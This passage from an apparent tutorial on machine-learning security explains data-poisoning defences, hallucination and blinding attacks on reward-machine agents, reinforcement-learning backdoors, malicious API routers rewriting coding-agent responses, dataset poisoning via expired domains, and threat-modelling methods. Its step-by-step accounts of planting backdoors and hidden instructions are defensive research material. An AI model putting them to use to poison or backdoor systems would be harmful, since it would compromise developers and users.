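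The main drawback of partitioning is that each classifier sees only a small part of the data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that this is hard to avoid. It conjectures that if a learner needs at least n records to make an accurate prediction, a dataset of N records can withstand changes to at most about N/n of them. If so, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data. The conjecture would also help explain why the guarantee is so much weaker for photographs than for digits, which are easier to learn.

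*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by using each record to train several classifiers. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantees also cover backdoors if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. But the method would be hard to apply to large language models. A guarantee against 250 inserted documents, the number that planted a backdoor in the experiments described earlier, requires a lead of at least 500 votes, so a developer would have to train at least 500 models, each on a five-hundredth of the data.

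### False events and missing events

Training data isn't the only target. Nodari tested what happens when an attacker tampers with the information that a trained agent receives. These agents use the reward machines described earlier to track their progress. At each step, the detector reports a set of events σ, and the machine moves from its current state u to

u′ = δ(u, σ)

where δ is a fixed table of transitions. The state also serves as a memory, because each agent sees only the room it is in.

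In Cookie World, for example, the agent has to press a button in one room, which makes a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, and then find and eat the cookie. Reporting the button press moves the machine from "press the button" to "look for the cookie". A hallucination attack could report a press that never happened and send the agent to look for a cookie that doesn't exist. A blinding attack could remove the report of a real press, so the machine stays in "press the button".

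Formally, a hallucination attack is any function τ(t, σ) that replaces the true report σ at time t with some set of events. A blinding attack is a function of the same kind that also satisfies

τ(t, σ) ⊆ σ

at every step. Both are forms of tampering, since the agent never receives the original report.

Two other tasks use the same map of three rooms and a hallway. In Keys World, the agent has to fetch two keys, one at a time, to open two doors on the way to a goal. In Symbol World, it reads an instruction on which of three symbols to collect and where, and fails if it collects the wrong one. In all three tasks, 10% of moves have a random result.

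For each task, Nodari trained ten regular agents and ten with reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards during training for progress through the reward machine. Each test lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps. Without an attack, the agents always succeeded, in an average of 35.8 steps in Cookie World, 65.0 in Keys World and 18.6 in Symbol World. But only one regular Keys World agent had learned the task properly. Nodari discarded the other nine, most of which tried to walk through walls, so the regular results for that task come from a single agent.

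The simplest attacks were random. The table shows how often agents failed when the attacker interfered with half of all reports.

| Agents | Random false reports | Random removals |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, regular | 54.8% | 11.7% |
| Cookie World, shaped | 50.5% | 11.9% |
| Keys World, regular (one agent) | 80.9% | 59.1% |
| Keys World, shaped | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| Symbol World, regular | 7.1% | 0% |
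| Symbol World, shaped | 7.2% | 0.01% |

False reports did more damage than missing ones in every case. The difference was also large at lower rates of interference. With one report in ten affected, regular Cookie World agents failed 15.8% of the time when those reports were false and 1.5% when they were missing.

In Symbol World, agents failed only by collecting the wrong symbol, never by running out of time. Nodari infers that a false report mattered only if it looked like an instruction and arrived before the real one. In that case, the agent carried out the wrong task, and later interference made no difference. Removing events can't create a false instruction, so agents that missed a report just took a little longer.

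### Choosing what to hide

A more careful attacker, as in Nodari's event-blinding attack, starts by intercepting reports and passing them on unchanged while keeping a list of possible targets. The attacker prefers reports that occur in the most episodes, then those that appear early, then those that are rare overall. This phase needs only read access and doesn't affect the agent's performance, because the agent still receives every report. This fits Nodari's view that read-only attackers usually do little damage, but the experiments measured harm only by the agents' performance, not by what an attacker could learn.

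The attacker then hides the chosen report, either every time it appears or only during its first unbroken run. In a third variant, each new run has a 30%, 40% or 50% chance of starting the attack, which lasts until that run ends.

An edge-blinding attacker also reads the current state of the agent's reward machine and removes events only when they would trigger a chosen transition between states (an edge in the machine's diagram). The table shows the results when each attacker hid its target every time.

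| Agents | Event-blinding: reports altered | Event-blinding: failures | Edge-blinding: reports altered | Edge-blinding: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World, regular | 88.9% | 80.0% | 73.4% | 100% |
| Cookie World, shaped | 58.4% | 20.5% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Keys World, regular (one agent) | 100% | 100% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Keys World, shaped | 86.1% | 95.2% | 85.9% | 57.3% |
| Symbol World, regular | 98.9% | 70.1% | 73.2% | 11.6% |
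| Symbol World, shaped | 98.3% | 47.4% | 76.9% | 11.5% |

In the event-blinding attacks, the attacker always chose to hide a report that the agent was in an empty room, which could trap the agent. The regular Keys World agent never left the hallway where it started, so the attacker had to alter the same report for all 500 steps. The high rates of tampering are therefore partly a result of the attack's success, though they would still make the attack easy to detect.

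Hiding a report only for its first run was much less reliable. With event-blinding, it still made 70% of regular Cookie World attempts fail, but no more than 0.5% of attempts by shaped agents on any task. With edge-blinding, it caused no failures in Cookie World, because the agent could press the button again after the attacker hid the first press. The attacker had to hide every press to stop the agent from finishing.

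Edge-blinding had little effect in Symbol World because each of the nine possible instructions has its own transition. An attacker who blocks one transition affects about 11% of episodes.

The most striking result came from Keys World, where hiding one transition for its first run made the regular agent fail 66.4% of the time, although the attacker altered only 0.19% of reports. In the variants that started at random, the attacker altered as few as 0.13% of reports, the share that would result from hiding one report in each failed 500-step episode. However, Keys World is the only task with a single regular agent, and the same attack made the ten shaped agents fail only 4.3% of the time. The result therefore shows only that a single missing report can ruin an episode.

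To weigh damage against the risk of detection, Nodari scored each attack as

impact = 0.5 × √F / (T + 0.5)

where F is the failure rate and T is the share of reports altered. The constant 0.5 reflects an arbitrary assumption that altering 20% of reports gives a 50% chance of detection. By this measure, random false reports beat the best event-blinding attacks in both Cookie World and Keys World. Choosing a target carefully didn't always make up for being unable to add events.

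All three tasks are small and similar, as Nodari acknowledges, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in general. Still, like the snooping experiments on Atari agents, the edge-blinding results suggest that an attacker with more read access can sometimes succeed with less tampering.

### Rewriting an agent's training records

An attacker who can alter an agent's experience during training can plant a backdoor. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on agents that play Atari games, using a small patch in the corner of the screen as the trigger. In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker could change the screen, the agent's action and its reward, while in the weaker version they could change only the screen and the reward. When the patch was present, the attacker set the reward to +1 for the action they wanted and −1 for any other. Altering 20,000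 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to plant the backdoor. The agents played normally until the patch appeared, then played badly.

Many training programs limit rewards to a fixed range, which can defeat attacks that depend on unusually large ones. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple example. One action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the attacker's preferred action ends the game with nothing. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the good action is worth

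0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9

If rewards can't exceed 1, the attacker can make the bad action worth at most 1, and the agent will still prefer the good one.

Rathbun and colleagues get round this by altering the record of what the agent did. After an episode ends, their attacker looks for actions that led to high rewards. The attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the stored action with the target action. For example, if a car drove straight on and did well, the altered record shows that it saw the trigger, turned right and did well. The agent learns to turn right whenever it sees the trigger, even if that takes it off the road. The attack succeeded 100% of the time in several environments while keeping rewards within their normal range.

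Here the attacker gains by changing the connection between genuine records. The good outcome really happened, so a check for implausible rewards won't flag it. A log of the agent's actions that the attacker couldn't alter would reveal the change.

### Intercepting messages between components

Blinding attacks require the attacker to get between the detector and the agent. Nodari considers this plausible if the two run as separate programs or communicate over a network. Many coding agents already have a third party in a similar position because they reach language models through an API router, a service that forwards requests to one or more model providers from a single address.

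*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router therefore handles every prompt, response and tool request as plain text, and the agent can't tell whether the router has replaced a response. To detect a substitution, the agent would need something the router can't forge, such as the provider's digital signature on each response.

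A coding agent's responses can contain file edits and commands, so someone who changes them can change what the agent does on the user's computer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites research that found malicious routers in use that could alter tool requests or steal secrets. It also cites work showing that an intermediary can rewrite a harmless response before the agent acts on it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this, because the intermediary changes the response after the model has written it.

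### Replacing what a dataset links to

An attacker can sometimes buy tampering access. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

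The attacker can't change the captions or the list, but may not need to. Carlini and colleagues picked images from domains that were on sale for $1,000 in total, and replaced 1,000 of them, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. Models trained on this copy misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. In a second test, the researchers got a safety filter to flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

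To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought six domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none.

Dataset maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image so that developers can reject any that have changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, and the researchers also added support for the checks to the most popular download program. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. Two older datasets had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download the images did not check them.

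Strict checks can also reject harmless changes. About 183 million images in LAION-400M, or 45% of the total, had changed by August 2022, and the researchers found nothing malicious among the domains they sampled. Websites routinely resize and re-encode images. A developer who rejects every changed image would lose much of the dataset, but accepting small changes would let an attacker make them too.

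An attacker can corrupt training data taken from Wikipedia with an edit that stays on the site only briefly. Many developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month. The snapshot software copies articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict roughly when it will reach a given article and edit the page just before. Volunteers usually reverse malicious edits within minutes, but an edit that has already been copied stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to reverse the bad ones.

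### Altering stored weights

An attacker who can alter a model's weights doesn't have to influence its training. In the spam filter, an intruder who can edit the table of word scores can give "tender" any score with a single change. The change takes effect at once and lasts until the provider next retrains the filter.

Changing a single bit can greatly alter a small model's output. The logistic regression described earlier has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, so for the input (1, 0) the log-odds are 2.5 and the score is 0.92. Computers usually store a number's sign in a single bit. If an attacker flips that bit for the first weight, the weight becomes −2, the log-odds fall to −1.5 and the score drops to 0.18. In a large network, most single changes would have much less effect, so an attacker would need either to know which weights to change or to retrain the model on poisoned data and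 replace the whole file.

Attackers can also publish altered models for others to download. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that models on public sites such as Hugging Face can contain backdoors. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) notes that such attacks change how a model behaves instead of adding malicious software. A virus scanner that looks for harmful code may therefore miss them.

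As with the photographs described earlier, a checksum reveals only changes made after it was computed. It will still match if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

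## How should a threat model state the attacker's access?

In published attacks, researchers often assume that the attacker can alter a tenth of the training data or send a model thousands of queries. A threat model for a particular system has to start from what people can actually reach, which varies a lot between systems.

### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI models in industry. They ran the survey from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Participants with several projects answered for one of them.

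In the most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, third parties could submit inputs and see outputs but couldn't reach the training data or the model. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access to any of these. The table shows how many participants gave third parties the access that various attacks need. Many participants skipped questions, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

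| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Copying a model by watching it | Outputs only | About 10% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Planting and using a backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Designing adversarial inputs from the weights | Inputs and the model | 4.1% |

The figures for poisoning and backdoors count only direct access to the finished training set. Among participants who gave outsiders no such access, at least 42% took some of their training data from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from public sources. An outsider may be able to inject data at such a source, though not every public source accepts contributions and some companies check what they collect. The published results also don't separate outsiders who can only read the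 training data from those who can add to or alter it, and reading isn't enough for poisoning.

A threat model should also state how many queries the attacker can make. Of 40 papers on model extraction that Grosse and colleagues compared with their results, 35 described attacks that need at least 100 queries. About 16% of participants in their study allowed some queries but fewer than 100, 13% set a higher limit, and 16% set none. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers allow the attacker too many queries. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on every system with a higher limit, and about 24% of participants' systems would allow it.

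The survey found no significant link between how much participants knew about AI security and how much access they gave outsiders. It relied on participants to report the access routes they knew about. About three-quarters of their companies were headquartered in North America or Europe. The survey also took place before agents that read email and web pages became common, so outsiders may now have injection access to more systems.

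### What attackers choose to do

Attackers with access don't always use it as researchers expect. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed about 4,600 screenshots of web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain in July 2022, and found 100 that someone might have altered to fool it. The tricks were simple, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and an attacker could use them without the model's weights or a copy of the model. But the sample would miss any page that fooled the detector completely, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about.

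Attackers also face defences other than the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of spam defence at Facebook, which check for automated traffic, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and finally forbidden content. Posting requires an account but some reading doesn't, so write access is harder to get. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A threat model that gave this spammer ordinary query access would overstate how much they can learn from each attempt.

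The number of queries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The two-person winning team used only 320 queries, but it finished on the last of the contest's 42 days and relied on detailed knowledge of web pages. Another contestant, working alone, finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982 queries, probably with a program that needed little human effort. A limit of 500 queries would have blocked these two easier attacks but not the winning one.

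In 2025, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, which resist adversarial inputs but usually make more mistakes on ordinary ones. Suppose a normal model has accuracy A, a share p of its inputs are attacks that always succeed, and making the model robust lowers its accuracy by z. If every error costs the same and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

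z = pA

For a model with 95% accuracy that faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, a robust replacement is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate.

As Raff and colleagues acknowledge, a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary error. If it costs k times as much, their equation becomes

z = kpA / (1 − p + kp)

The robust model needs to be only 86.3% accurate when k is 10, and only 47.3% accurate when k is 100. The case against robust models therefore depends heavily on how much damage an attack would do.

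They also use their own judgement to rate attacks by how much the attacker knows. They consider adversarial inputs realistic when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model, and poisoning unrealistic or impractical however much the attacker knows. They doubt that stealing a model is easier than building one. These ratings are for an average company and can be badly wrong for a particular one. For example, spammers have tried to skew Gmail's filter, and Anthropic's account of the distillation of Claude suggests that some competitors find copying worthwhile.

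### From assets to feasible attacks

Since averages say little about a particular system, its owner has to work out who can do what. One way is to:

1. List the assets at each stage, from data collection through training to deployment.
2. Record each kind of attacker's access to each asset, including any limits on it.
3. Add the weaker capabilities that each recorded one implies.
4. Look for ways to turn one kind of access into another, especially reading into writing.
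5. Compare the result with the minimum access that known attacks need.
6. Rate the feasibility and the impact of each remaining attack separately.

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists 15 assets in a typical system. Some are easy to forget, such as the process for labeling data, the store of past models and the test a new model must pass before it goes into service. Someone who can tamper with that test might get a bad model approved without touching its training data. Bitton and colleagues also distinguish queries that return scores from queries that return only decisions, which are less informative.

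For the second step, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) provides questions for Microsoft's security reviews, such as who can contribute to the training data, whether the system trains on user inputs, and how the developers would know if someone had poisoned the data.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues turn a similar procedure into an algorithm. At each stage, security staff record which of the nine capabilities described earlier an attacker could gain over each asset. For components from other companies, they record what they assume an attacker could have done before the component arrived, and justify the assumption with evidence such as the supplier's reputation or records of the data's origin. These entries form the attacker's footprint. A separate knowledge base lists the minimum capabilities each known attack requires, and a program checks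 whether the footprint contains them. When researchers publish a new attack, staff can add it to the knowledge base and repeat the check without analysing the whole product again.

This check can give the wrong result if staff combine different attackers' access in one footprint. Suppose an employee can add training data to an advert classifier but can't submit adverts, while an advertiser can submit adverts but can't add training data. A combined footprint would make a backdoor look feasible, although neither person could plant and use one alone. They could do it together, so if collusion is plausible, the threat model should include the pair as an additional attacker.

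The fourth step often requires looking beyond a single computer. Bitton and colleagues extended a program that draws attack graphs, which show how one step in an attack makes another possible. Ordinary versions of such programs treat a training file like any other file, so they don't show that someone who changes it can also affect the decisions of a model running elsewhere.

Read access can also make existing write access more useful. Raff and colleagues describe a flaw in Cylance's antivirus product. The product used a list of trusted programs to avoid false alarms. Anyone with a copy of the product could work out what was on the list, then insert text from it into malicious files so that the product accepted them.

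### How FRAME scores attacks

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates much of the comparison and rating. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. The questions cover how easily this attacker could meet various conditions and how severe different kinds of harm would be. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system, and FRAME converts the answers to numbers between 0 and 1.

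To find an attack's feasibility, FRAME multiplies the scores for all the conditions it needs, so an attack with an impossible condition scores zero. It puts the products on a logarithmic scale and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. It then estimates the attack's success rate from published experiments on similar systems. For an attack that works only through digital inputs, the final score is

risk = 10 × feasibility × success rate × impact

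with a maximum of 10. For example, an attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.5 and an impact of 0.9 would score 3.6. For attacks that can also work through physical objects, such as an altered road sign, FRAME combines the likelihoods of the two routes.

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six systems, including one that ranks product reviews for an online shop. The assumed attacker could post reviews by posing as a buyer. FRAME gave its highest score, 5.98, to an attack that repeatedly rewrites a review and checks where it appears in the list. Copying the model scored 2.68. The system's owners agreed with FRAME's ranking of the attacks, and a group of three experts gave FRAME an average accuracy of 9 out of 10 across the six systems. But the experts had already seen FRAME's results, which may have influenced them, and the evaluation didn't compare FRAME's predictions with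 real attacks.

FRAME describes access less precisely than the procedure above. A single question covers both injecting and altering training data, so it can't fully distinguish a customer who adds a review from an intruder who rewrites old ones. FRAME also has no question about how many queries the attacker can send, which the experts recommended adding. Its success rates come from academic papers, where attackers often have more access than outsiders do in practice. Because FRAME rescales feasibility across the attacks on a system, the most feasible one gets a 1 even if it is difficult. The scores are therefore better for ranking one attacker's options than for comparing two attackers or two systems.

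Shapira and colleagues show how a defence could change the ranking of attacks by supposing that training the review model on adversarial inputs would cut the top attack's success rate to 30%. They multiply the attack's score by 0.3, which lowers it from 5.98 to 1.80 and puts it below copying the model. But the original score already includes a success rate, so it should be multiplied by the new rate divided by the old one. If the attack had previously succeeded 60% of the time, its score should only halve, to 2.99, and it would still rank first.

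### A customer who seems read-only

Suppose a company's support assistant answers customers' questions through a chat window and looks up information in a wiki that all employees can edit. Every month, the company retrains the assistant's model on conversations that customers have rated. The assistant's designers call customers "read-only" because customers can ask questions but can't edit the wiki or the model.

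The table's second column gives the designers' view, and the third gives the customer's access as found by tracing where the data goes. The last column gives the access of an employee who can edit the wiki but doesn't use the chat.

| Asset | Customer, at first sight | Customer, after tracing | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | None | Partial read, through answers based on its pages | Read, inject and tamper |
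| Rated conversations | None | Inject, by rating an answer | Influence, if customers rate answers based on altered pages |
| Model weights | Query access | Query access, plus influence at the next retraining | Influence, through those same conversations |
| Answers to other customers | None | Influence, after retraining | Influence at once, through the wiki |
| Other customers' conversations | None | Possible indirect read, if the model memorises them | None |

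Each rating adds a record to the training data, so the customer has injection access and could try the feedback poisoning described earlier. Marshall and colleagues recommend asking whether the system trains on inputs from users, and designers who had asked this would have found this route.

A customer may have other routes to injection or tampering access. If support staff copy solved cases into the wiki, a customer could hide instructions in a complaint, and the assistant might later retrieve and follow them. If someone has left an administrator's password on a wiki page, the assistant might include it in an answer, which could give the customer tampering access.

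With the access in the third column, a customer could try to copy the model, recover text from its training data or poison the model through ratings. The customer can't alter another customer's question on its way to the model, because they have no access to it. The company can shorten the list of feasible attacks by changing the system. If it stops training on rated conversations, the customer loses injection access to the training data but can still try to copy the model.

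Whether poisoning is practical depends on the limits on the attacker's access. If each account can rate 50 answers a day, one customer could submit 200 malicious ratings in four days. Hillel and colleagues used 200 malicious ratings among 2,000 to make a small model write less secure code. An analyst might therefore rate this attack as feasible, with a low impact if the assistant only answers questions about opening hours and a much higher impact if it tells customers where to send payments.

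### Comparing a likely attack with a costly one

The company can combine the two ratings by estimating how much each attack would cost in an average year:

expected loss = probability × cost

Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that a competitor will copy the assistant by querying it, at a cost to the company of 20,000. There is also a 1% chance that an intruder will tamper with the training data, at a cost of 2 million. These figures are invented. They give

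reading: 0.5 × 20,000 = 10,000
tampering: 0.01 × 2,000,000 = 20,000

Tampering has twice the expected loss, although it is much less likely. Modest changes to the estimates can reverse the order:

| Change to the estimates | Reading | Tampering | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 20,000 | Tampering |
| Reading is certain | 20,000 | 20,000 | Equal |
| Reading costs 50,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | Reading |
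| Tampering has a 0.4% chance | 10,000 | 8,000 | Reading |
| Tampering costs 800,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | Reading |

In the original estimates, reading is 50 times as likely as tampering, but tampering causes 100 times the loss when it happens, so tampering has twice the expected loss. Reading would have the larger expected loss only if the first ratio were greater than the second.

The company's own history may not help it choose between these estimates, because ten years without an incident are likely under both. The probability is 90% if tampering has a 1% chance each year, and 96% if the chance is 0.4%. The company also can't take the chance of tampering from a CVSS score, which measures a flaw's severity. It can instead try a range of plausible values and see whether its decision changes.

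The calculation also has to include what an attacker might do after reading. Suppose 2% of successful reading attacks reveal a password that the attacker then uses to tamper with the data. This adds

0.5 × 0.02 × 2,000,000 = 20,000

to the expected loss from reading, for a total of 30,000. Reading is now the larger risk, even though copying the model costs the company no more than before.

It can make sense for the company to deal first with the attack that has the smaller expected loss. Suppose, using the original estimates, that a query limit costs 2,000 a year and halves the chance of copying. It saves 5,000, for a net gain of 3,000. Raff and colleagues suggest signing each training record together with its label, so that anyone can detect later changes. If signing costs 15,000 a year and halves the chance of tampering, it saves only 10,000 and isn't worth buying on these figures. A small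 company might still pay for it, because a loss of 2 million could put it out of business.

### Common errors

The support assistant's designers made the common mistake of labeling a person "read-only" instead of labeling that person's access to each asset. They would have been less likely to overlook the ratings if they had listed the wiki and the rated conversations separately.

Another mistake is to grant query access without a budget. "The attacker can query the model" covers both someone who gets ten answers a day and someone who gets a million. The budget should specify what each answer contains, what period the limit covers and whether it applies to an account or a person. A limit of 1,000 queries per account does little to stop an attacker with 1,000 accounts. The threat model should set a similar limit on how much data an attacker with write access can add.

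Analysts can also confuse an agent's permissions with the attacker's. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a coding agent that can edit a project's files and run its build program. An attacker asks the agent to use one of a company's internal packages, and the agent adds the package's name without specifying that it comes from a private source. If the attacker has published a malicious package with the same name, the build program may download that one instead.

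Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues list write access to the project's dependency file as a requirement for this attack. The agent has this access, so the attacker only has to get a request to the agent, know the internal package's name and publish another package under it. An analyst who looked only for people able to edit the file would miss everyone else who can send the agent a request.

It is also wrong to assume that an attacker can do everything the agent can. The agent may refuse, or the company may require a person to approve any change to the project's dependencies. The threat model should therefore record the attacker's own access, the agent's permissions and any checks between them. For a customer of the support assistant, which has no power to edit files, a complete entry could be quite short:

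> A customer can ask 200 questions a day per account and see the answers, but not token probabilities. They can rate 50 answers a day, and each rated conversation enters the next monthly training set. They can't edit the wiki, but staff may copy text from their complaints into it. One person can open several accounts.
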